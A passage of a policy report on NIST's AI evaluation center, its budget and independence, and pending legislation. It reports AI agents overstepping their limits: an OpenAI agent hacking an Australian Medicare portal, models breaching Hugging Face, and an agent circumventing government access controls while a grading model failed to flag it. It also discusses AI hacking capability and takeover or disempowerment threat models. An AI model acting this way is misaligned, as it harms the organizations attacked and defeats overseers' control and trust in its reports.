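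Experimental design, statistics and record-keeping carry over well between work on present harms and work on future risks, but subject knowledge, secure facilities and access to models do not. NIST could therefore save some effort by developing general methods once, but it would still need separate teams to apply them.

### An AI agent breaks into a Medicare portal

On June 19, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal run by Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from documents released to parliament. The agent was an internal one that lacked the usual safeguards of public models, and OpenAI had asked it to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from another health agency, it hacked into the portal and retrieved public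 and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records.

OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12 but did not tell Services Australia until September 10, when it emailed a public address for reporting security flaws. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days later. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) reports that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticized the company's response.

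The breach weakens the claim that security risks are speculative, because an AI agent attacked a government computer without anyone telling it to. It does not show that an agent could cause a catastrophe or resist being switched off. It also fits poorly into the usual categories, since no criminal was behind the attack and the harm had already happened. A test limited to what attackers could do with a model might have missed the problem.

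In July, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test of their hacking ability, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). By September 26, the company had notified more than 100 organizations of "misaligned agent activity," as TechSpot's *OpenAI's rogue AI problem grows as more than 100 organizations receive warnings* (2026) reports. By mid-October it had disclosed 19 incidents, most of them from May or June. Forlini's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026) describes several.

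These numbers are not enough to calculate a reliable rate. OpenAI searched billions of runs, so such behavior may be rare, but the search could have missed cases. Outsiders also depend heavily on what the company chooses to publish. Fortune (2026) says that OpenAI confirmed another incident, in which a swarm of its agents hijacked a German wiki site, only after Reuters reported it.

One of the 19 incidents also shows how a measurement error can make a system more dangerous. An OpenAI agent got around the access controls of a government website and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. The AI model that graded its work did not consistently mark this as wrong. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, argues that a scoring program that misses cheating during training rewards it, which makes the system more likely to cheat again. ASD (2026), Australia's cyber intelligence agency, already advises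 people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to have a person review what they do.

### Mythos Preview and attacks by people

The hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview is a different kind of evidence, because testers measured it before anyone had reported major damage. In April, Anthropic said it had used the model to find thousands of previously unknown flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It gave the model only to selected organizations so that they could repair their software.

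According to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model succeeded in 73% of attempts at expert-level hacking puzzles, which no model could solve before April 2025. Mythos Preview was also the first model to finish The Last Ones, the practice attack later used to test Kimi K3, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The institute later found that a newer version succeeded in 6 of 10. The network had no defenders in either test.

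Some security specialists thought the alarm was excessive. A month after the release, Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) reported that the industry had reacted more calmly than governments. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) reviewed the public evidence and reached a conclusion between the two views. It estimated that the model was about seven months ahead of the trend at exploiting known flaws, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months.

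Mythos Preview's advantage at *finding* flaws was less clear. In May, 21 organizations recorded serious flaws at a level 262% above that of 2025, but spending on the search had also risen sharply. In curl, which is widely used and heavily checked software, the model found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Mythos Preview therefore shows that a dangerous capability can be real and measurable while the damage it would do remains uncertain.

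People are also already using AI to carry out attacks. *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (*Claims Journal*, 2026) describes a hacker who spent a few thousand dollars to break into the websites of more than 100 companies. *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public record of attacks in which investigators state or credibly suspect the use of AI, lists 5 for 2023, 27 for 2024, 80 for 2025 and 177 for 2026 up to November 17. AI did some of the attack work itself in 16% of the 2025 cases and 45% of the 2026 cases.

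These are counts of published reports, and journalists and security firms have probably been looking harder, so attacks may have grown more slowly than the list. But experts interviewed for *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) also link the growth to the new models. Hacking with AI now meets this report's definition of a present harm, while the evidence on biological and chemical weapons still consists mostly of tests.

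### How large are the other present harms?

Researchers have good evidence that hiring tools can discriminate. In 2024, Kyra Wilson and Aylin Caliskan of the University of Washington had three language models rank résumés that differed in the applicants' names. The models favored names associated with white people in 85% of comparisons and names associated with Black people in 9%. Wilson, Caliskan and colleagues then asked 528 people to choose candidates with advice from a simulated AI system. Without biased advice, people chose candidates of different races at equal rates. When the system favored one race, they followed its advice up to 90% of the time, so having a person make the final decision was a weak safeguard.

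The number of applicants rejected because of bias is much harder to estimate. In May 2025, a federal judge allowed an age discrimination lawsuit against the software company Workday to proceed as a collective action. Workday said in the case that employers had rejected 1.1 billion applications through its tools during the period concerned, but it denies that the tools discriminate. If bias caused one in a thousand of those rejections, it affected 1.1 million applications, but nobody knows whether the true share is higher, lower or zero.

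Wrongful decisions about benefits are easier to count, because officials eventually check the claims. In 2024 *The Guardian* reported that a British government algorithm had led officials to investigate more than 200,000 legitimate housing benefit claims over three years. About two-thirds of the claims it marked as high-risk were legitimate. The 200,000 figure measures how many people the errors reached, not how much money they lost, since people can be investigated without losing their benefits.

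Evidence on the scale of harm from chatbots comes largely from the companies. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. It had 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week. Many of them would have been in distress without a chatbot, and some may have received useful help. Several families have sued AI companies over the deaths of relatives. Such cases may establish what happened to one person, but they can't show whether chatbots raise or lower the suicide rate.

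As in security, incident databases can show that incidents happen, but not how many go unreported. The AI Incident Database, for example, records a 2025 privacy breach involving ChatGPT and applicants to a housing program in New South Wales, but not how common such breaches are. The gap in evidence between the two sides is therefore smaller than either tends to claim.

### Could small harms add up to a catastrophe?

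Some researchers reject the division between present harms and future risks. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh, whom Hoes and Gilardi cite, distinguishes two ways AI could lead to an existential catastrophe. A decisive catastrophe would be sudden, such as an AI system seizing power. An accumulative one would build up from smaller harms, including manipulation, surveillance and economic disruption, which weaken a society until it can't survive a shock it would once have withstood. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025) quotes an expert who thought people were wrong to trace catastrophic risk to rogue AI instead of "slow structural harms to society that accumulate".

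In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe another danger that would develop slowly. Governments and companies serve people partly because they need people's work, taxes and cooperation. If AI systems replaced most of that contribution, institutions would have less reason to respond to what people want, even if no system ever rebelled. On this view, a benefits office that lets a program make its decisions and stops listening to appeals is a small example of the danger.

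The main question for these theories is whether societies repair the damage faster than it builds up. Suppose that wrongful decisions cause 2% of households to lose trust in the benefits office each year, and that the office wins back half of the distrustful households before the next year's losses. Distrust levels off at

2% / 0.5 = 4%

If the office won back only a tenth of the people who distrust it each year, distrust would keep rising until it reached 2% / 0.1 = 20%. The office makes no more mistakes here than in the first case, but it is much worse at recovering from them. An accumulative catastrophe therefore requires harms that damage a society's ability to correct its errors, and nobody has shown that AI's present harms do this on a large scale. Scandals can also strengthen that ability by leading to better rules.

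People on both sides could object to joining the two problems. A biologist could point out that a sudden epidemic can happen without a gradual decline beforehand, so a fairer hiring program would do nothing to prevent one. A civil rights lawyer could argue that a rejected applicant deserves a remedy whether or not her case contributes to a catastrophe, and shouldn't have to present it as an early warning to be heard. And if every harm might contribute to a collapse, the theory doesn't help an agency like NIST choose what to test.

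Political campaigners have a more modest reason to link present harms with future risks. Trippenbach and colleagues argue that concern about everyday harms could build public demand for wider AI policy. That could work for measures that address both, such as independent audits or incident reporting, but voters worried about jobs and children might still see no reason to pay for a secure biology laboratory.

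NIST could help measure recovery for both kinds of risk. It could define how to record the time between a failure and its discovery, and between its discovery and when the people affected hear of it. In the Medicare case, OpenAI took at most 54 days to find the breach and at least another 29 to notify the agency. A benefits office could keep the same record for each claim it wrongly refused. The measure would be of little use for an irreversible harm, such as the release of a dangerous virus, where most of the effort has to go into prevention.

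## Does NIST have the money and independence for the job?

Recording how quickly companies find and report failures would add to the Center's already long list of work, and its budget is small. For fiscal 2026, which ended on September 30, Congress let NIST spend up to $10 million on the Center. That is about one-eighth of what the Center's British counterpart gets, according to an Associated Press article that ABC News carried on November 8. The Center also has no permanent director, and no statute requires it to exist.

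### What each figure covers

Articles and letters about NIST's AI work cite several different sums. Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 Appropriations* quotes the instructions that accompanied the 2026 spending law. Congress told NIST to put at least $55 million into AI research and measurement, and allowed it to use up to $10 million for AI work through the Center. The $55 million is a minimum for the whole agency, while the $10 million is a maximum for one part of it. Most of the other figures come from NIST's *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Submission*, the administration's request for the following year:

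| Figure | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Up to $10 million | The Center in 2026, under the limit Congress set |
| $11 million | The Center's existing budget, as NIST's request counts it |
| At least $55 million | All of NIST's AI work in 2026, including the Center |
| $56 million | The same work, as a line in NIST's budget |
| $70 million | What NIST expected to commit to AI in 2026, apparently including money left from earlier years |
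| $73 million | The request for all AI work in 2027, with $27 million for the Center |
| $1.85 billion | All of NIST in 2026, including $663 million for projects that members of Congress chose |

*NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026), a June presentation by two NIST officials, puts the request for the Center at $28 million, compared with $27 million in the formal request. The officials apparently counted the increase from the 2026 budget, whereas the formal request first adjusts that budget for inflation.

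In 2025, NIST committed about $38 million of the $51 million it had for AI, and had 67 full-time equivalents for 81 positions. The federal hiring freeze that began in January 2025 probably contributed. More money will help only if NIST can also fill the jobs.

### What $10 million pays for

NIST's 2026 budget includes 93 positions for AI but does not list the Center's separately. The 2027 request, in which NIST asked for $16 million and 34 positions to expand the Center, allows a rough estimate. That is about $470,000 per position, including computing, contracts and equipment. At that rate, $10 million would support about 21 people. They would have to test American and foreign models, write guidelines, follow China's progress, coordinate with half a dozen departments and represent the country abroad.

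A single uplift trial could use more than a sixth of the Center's yearly budget limit. A trial that can reliably detect a difference of 8 percentage points needs about 880 participants. If each cost $2,000 in fees, supplies and supervision, the total would be nearly $1.8 million.

The Center supplements its budget with outside help. Scale AI wrote the DualChem chemistry questions, other agencies lend experts, and developers provide access to unreleased models. But this makes the Center depend on the industry it evaluates, because a developer that dislikes a result can decline to share its next model. The Associated Press reports that OpenAI has asked policymakers to give the Center more money and support. A company can have a good reason to want this, since customers would trust a capable public tester more than the company's own report. It may also hope that a stronger federal tester will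 persuade Congress to override state laws.

In *House Letter FY27 NIST CAISI Funding* (2026), Americans for Responsible Innovation and 25 other signatories asked Congress in April to raise NIST's AI funding. The signatories include AI safety groups, universities, a software trade association and Workday, the defendant in the age discrimination lawsuit. They want NIST to measure AI's "capabilities, limitations, and potential risks" but do not say how it should divide the money among those risks.

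The administration wants the whole $16 million increase to go to the Center, with $11 million for rapid testing and $5 million for research, published evaluations and the promotion of AI that "protects free speech and American values". The rest of NIST's AI work, including its work on bias, would stay at about $46 million, so the Center's share of the AI funding would rise from 19% to 37%. The new staff would include five AI evaluation scientists and two specialists in cyber offense, but none of the 34 job titles refers to social science or civil rights.

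The administration requested an increase for only one NIST program, AI. It proposed cutting the agency's total funding to $854 million, including a $53 million reduction in fundamental and applied metrology, the measurement research on which NIST built its reputation. Congress may not agree, since for 2026 it rejected a proposed $150 million cut to NIST's research and standards work, according to the Senate Appropriations Committee's *FY26 CJS Conference Bill Summary*.

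### The directors and the White House

The Center lost two directors in 2026. The government hired the first in April and fired that person within days, the Associated Press reported. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Head of America's AI safety agency resigns after three months* that the successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months. Bennet (2026) reported in *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director* that Arvind Raman, the director of NIST, was acting head. Raman, a former dean of engineering at Purdue University, had won Senate confirmation only that month, NIST (2026) announced. He now runs both the Center and NIST, which has about 2,700 positions.

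Two former government officials told the Associated Press that the Center's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute the Center's findings to please the technology industry. Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists said she hoped to see "nonpartisan or bipartisan technocratic experts" in such institutions. Others think the connection could give the Center more prominence and perhaps more money.

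The same arrangement could have either effect. Suppose the Center discovers, a week before the planned release of an American model, that the model can break into hospital networks. With a direct line to the White House, the Center could get a senior official to call the developer that day. The official could also ask the Center to soften its report before other agencies saw it. Because the reporting is informal, outsiders might never learn which had happened.

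The public evidence doesn't settle the matter. The firing in April makes political pressure plausible, but nobody has publicly identified a finding that the White House changed. The administration asked for more money for the Center months before the new arrangement came to light, so the request is weak evidence that reporting to the White House brings influence. As a safeguard, the Center could file a dated copy of each finding before sending it out, and the Commerce Department's inspector general could compare that copy with the version other agencies receive.

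### Has the Center stopped publishing?

On June 10, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* that the Center had been ordered to stop publishing reports on what leading AI models can do. Hsiao cited unnamed people familiar with the matter. Members of Congress began asking about the missing reports in August, and the Associated Press wrote on November 8 that the Center had stopped publishing its research.

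The Center's output shows a narrower halt. After the June account, it published assessments of three Chinese models: GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3. These are its documents since August:

- the assessment of GLM-5.3, a model that came out on August 14;
- the practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation, from the fall;
- the draft on uplift studies that NIST released on November 24.

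The halt has therefore ended for guidance, and some reports on Chinese models came out even while it was in force. It appears to continue for reports devoted to American models. In late 2024 the Center and its British counterpart published evaluations of new models from Anthropic and OpenAI, but NIST's public pages contain nothing similar from recent months.

This fits poorly with the administration's own budget request. NIST set a target of eight published evaluations of frontier models in fiscal 2027, or four if Congress refused the increase. NIST could meet that target with reports on Chinese models alone, but American hospitals and banks would learn little from them about the products they are most likely to buy.

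The Associated Press compares the Center with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crashes cars into walls and shares the results with the public. The comparison has limits because a crash result doesn't help anyone cause a crash. Still, the Center could publish scores for American models without revealing its test tasks.

Congress can ask for explanations but may wait a long time for them. In October the senior Democrat on the House Science Committee, Zoe Lofgren, was still demanding that the Commerce and Energy secretaries answer earlier oversight requests, according to House Science Committee Democrats' *Lofgren Requests Answers to Outstanding Oversight Requests* (2026). Courts offer another route, but it can also be slow. In the lawsuit over the unpublished framework for testing models, a White House office declined to produce key documents despite an agreement it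 made in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

### Should NIST judge products at all?

Some people worried about NIST's neutrality before Trump returned to office. In August 2024, CNAS's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence Must Not Undermine NIST’s Integrity* argued that the agency had succeeded by keeping politics out of science and focusing on measurement. It warned against proposals that NIST evaluate AI systems itself, and said an "increasingly politicized" AI Safety Institute made the danger worse.

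Companies and foreign governments adopt voluntary standards largely because they trust the people who wrote them. A laboratory that buys NIST's cholesterol powder has no reason to suspect that NIST favors a competitor. If NIST announced that one company's model was dangerous, that company might look for a hidden motive in the next standard NIST proposed, even a routine one on documentation.

NIST's face recognition tests are good evidence against this worry in general, because vendors still submit their algorithms after many years of NIST publishing error rates for named products. But every vendor takes the same test, and NIST publishes all the results without deciding which error rate is acceptable. The Center meets these conditions only in part. It describes its methods, but it publishes the weaknesses of Chinese models in detail and gives American developers their results in confidence.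 Differences in access to the models explain some of this, but the Center could treat American open-weight models the same way as Chinese ones. CNAS's warning therefore applies more to selective judgment than to testing in general.

Supporters of NIST's testing reply that nobody else in government is equipped for it. The April letter calls NIST "uniquely qualified" to help develop test methods and objective evaluations. This is somewhat overstated, because the National Security Agency knows more about hacking and the Energy Department more about nuclear weapons. But neither is a natural place to compare chatbots publicly, and both keep much of their work secret. Leaving evaluation to industry, as Michael Kratsios of the White House proposed in 2025, would spare NIST the controversy, but developers would then test their own products or choose who tests them.

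A third possibility is for NIST to judge the testers. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, the draft that would also override some state laws, would have the Center certify "independent verification organizations" to audit large developers, according to Cybersecurity Dive. NIST already runs a similar program that accredits testing and calibration laboratories. But the Center would need more staff, and an auditor that lost its certificate could accuse NIST of bias just as a developer could.

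### The bill to write the Center into law

Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, wants to give the Center a basis in law. The House Science Committee approved his AI Security and Innovation Act 29 to 0 on June 25, according to the committee's *Full Committee Markup*. The bill would rename the Center again, to the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and authorize $20 million a year for fiscal 2027 through 2032. Congress would still have to provide the money in a spending bill.

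Twenty million dollars would double the present limit, but it is less than the $27 million the administration requested. Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026) reports that Obernolte called the $20 million "insufficient" and offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million. He withdrew the amendment, saying that nobody could yet know the right amount. The committee's chairman, Brian Babin, also favored an increase but did not want the figure to endanger the bill.

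Under the House of Representatives' *AI Security and Innovation Act* (2026), as introduced, the Center's director would:

- evaluate and improve defenses against seven threats, including jailbreaks, data leakage and tampering with models;
- make voluntary agreements to test frontier systems for risks to national or economic security, including cyber, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats;
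- assess systems from the United States and from foreign adversaries, and compare the countries' progress;
- support NIST's laboratories in developing voluntary standards for testing, security and reliability;
- publish, within 180 days, a definition of the frontier systems that the law covers.

The last duty would bring some openness, because the NSA's threshold for a covered frontier model is classified. The bill also fills a gap in the 2020 statute by barring governments from regulating a developer's related activities with information the developer shares with the Center. NIST's request assumes salaries of $144,000 to $169,000 for senior technical staff, far below what leading AI companies pay. The bill would help with recruitment by letting the Commerce secretary hire up to 15 experts outside the normal rules and pay them as much as the vice president earns. Obernolte proposed removing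 the limit of 15, then withdrew that amendment too.

The bill does less for independence. It would include the director in White House discussions of AI policy and allow the director to send assessments directly to the National Security Council. That would write into law a reporting relationship that is now informal. But the director would have no fixed term or protection from dismissal, and would be allowed, but not required, to publish evaluations. The bill would not have prevented the firing in April or the halt in publication. It does allow the secretary to study whether the Center should move elsewhere in the Commerce Department or become a separate agency, which would be one way to protect NIST's neutrality. The law would expire after five years.

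### Present harms in the bills

Obernolte's text does not mention bias or discrimination. The Center might still cover them, since its director could assess "any relevant" AI system and the Center is to measure AI risks "including" those to national and economic security. But under another clause, the director must avoid unnecessarily duplicating NIST's work under section 278h–1, where Congress put the duty to support tests for bias. A director who did not want to test hiring programs could cite that clause and leave that work to the rest of NIST.

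The committee expanded the Center's subjects to include AI agents, explainability and AI systems that do AI research. Representative Valerie Foushee, a North Carolina Democrat, offered and then withdrew an amendment on assessing AI's safety for children. It was the proposal for the Center that dealt most directly with a present harm.

Other bills that the committee approved the same day do address present harms. One directs NIST to support research and standards for detecting AI-generated content and tracing its origin, which could help against deepfake fraud. Another would create a voluntary program and a national database for reporting AI flaws. It covers failures as well as security holes, so a hospital could perhaps report a triage model that misjudges patients who speak no English. A third would improve the measurement of data centers' energy and water use. Representative Luz Rivas,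 a California Democrat, had planned an amendment on how that use affects nearby communities. She did not offer it, and said that the majority had threatened to pull the bill if she did. None of these bills is mainly about discrimination.

### Where the bills and the 2027 budget stand

The American Institute of Physics' bill tracker, *AI Security and Innovation Act of 2026* (2026), lists no action on Obernolte's bill after the committee vote. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by January 3, 2027, when the present Congress ends. Congress could still attach the text to a larger bill, as it did when it included the 2020 statute on NIST's AI duties in the annual defense act. The Senate has its own proposal, *S. 3952* (2026), a bill on AI standards with two Republican and two Democratic sponsors.

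The budget for fiscal 2027, which began on October 1, is unsettled as well. The House Appropriations Committee's *H.R. 8845* (2026) would give NIST $1 billion for research, including $275 million for projects that members of Congress chose. The other $725 million is slightly less than the administration requested and well below the $844 million of 2026. The bill's paragraphs on NIST mention neither AI nor the Center, so they give no direction about present harms or security. A Senate committee draft dated November 12 was still awaiting markup, according to its cover page (Senate Appropriations Committee, 2026). The committee's *Explanatory Statement for Commerce, Justice, Science, and Related Agencies Appropriations Bill, 2027* supports AI research at NIST and other agencies as a way to make the country more competitive.

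A stopgap law funds the agencies whose budgets Congress has not passed. It runs until December 11, and the House of Representatives' *Amendment to the Senate Amendment to H.R. 1520* (2026) would extend it to March 19, 2027. Stopgap laws usually hold agencies to the previous year's rate of spending. At that rate, the Center would continue on about $10 million a year, without money for the 34 new positions.
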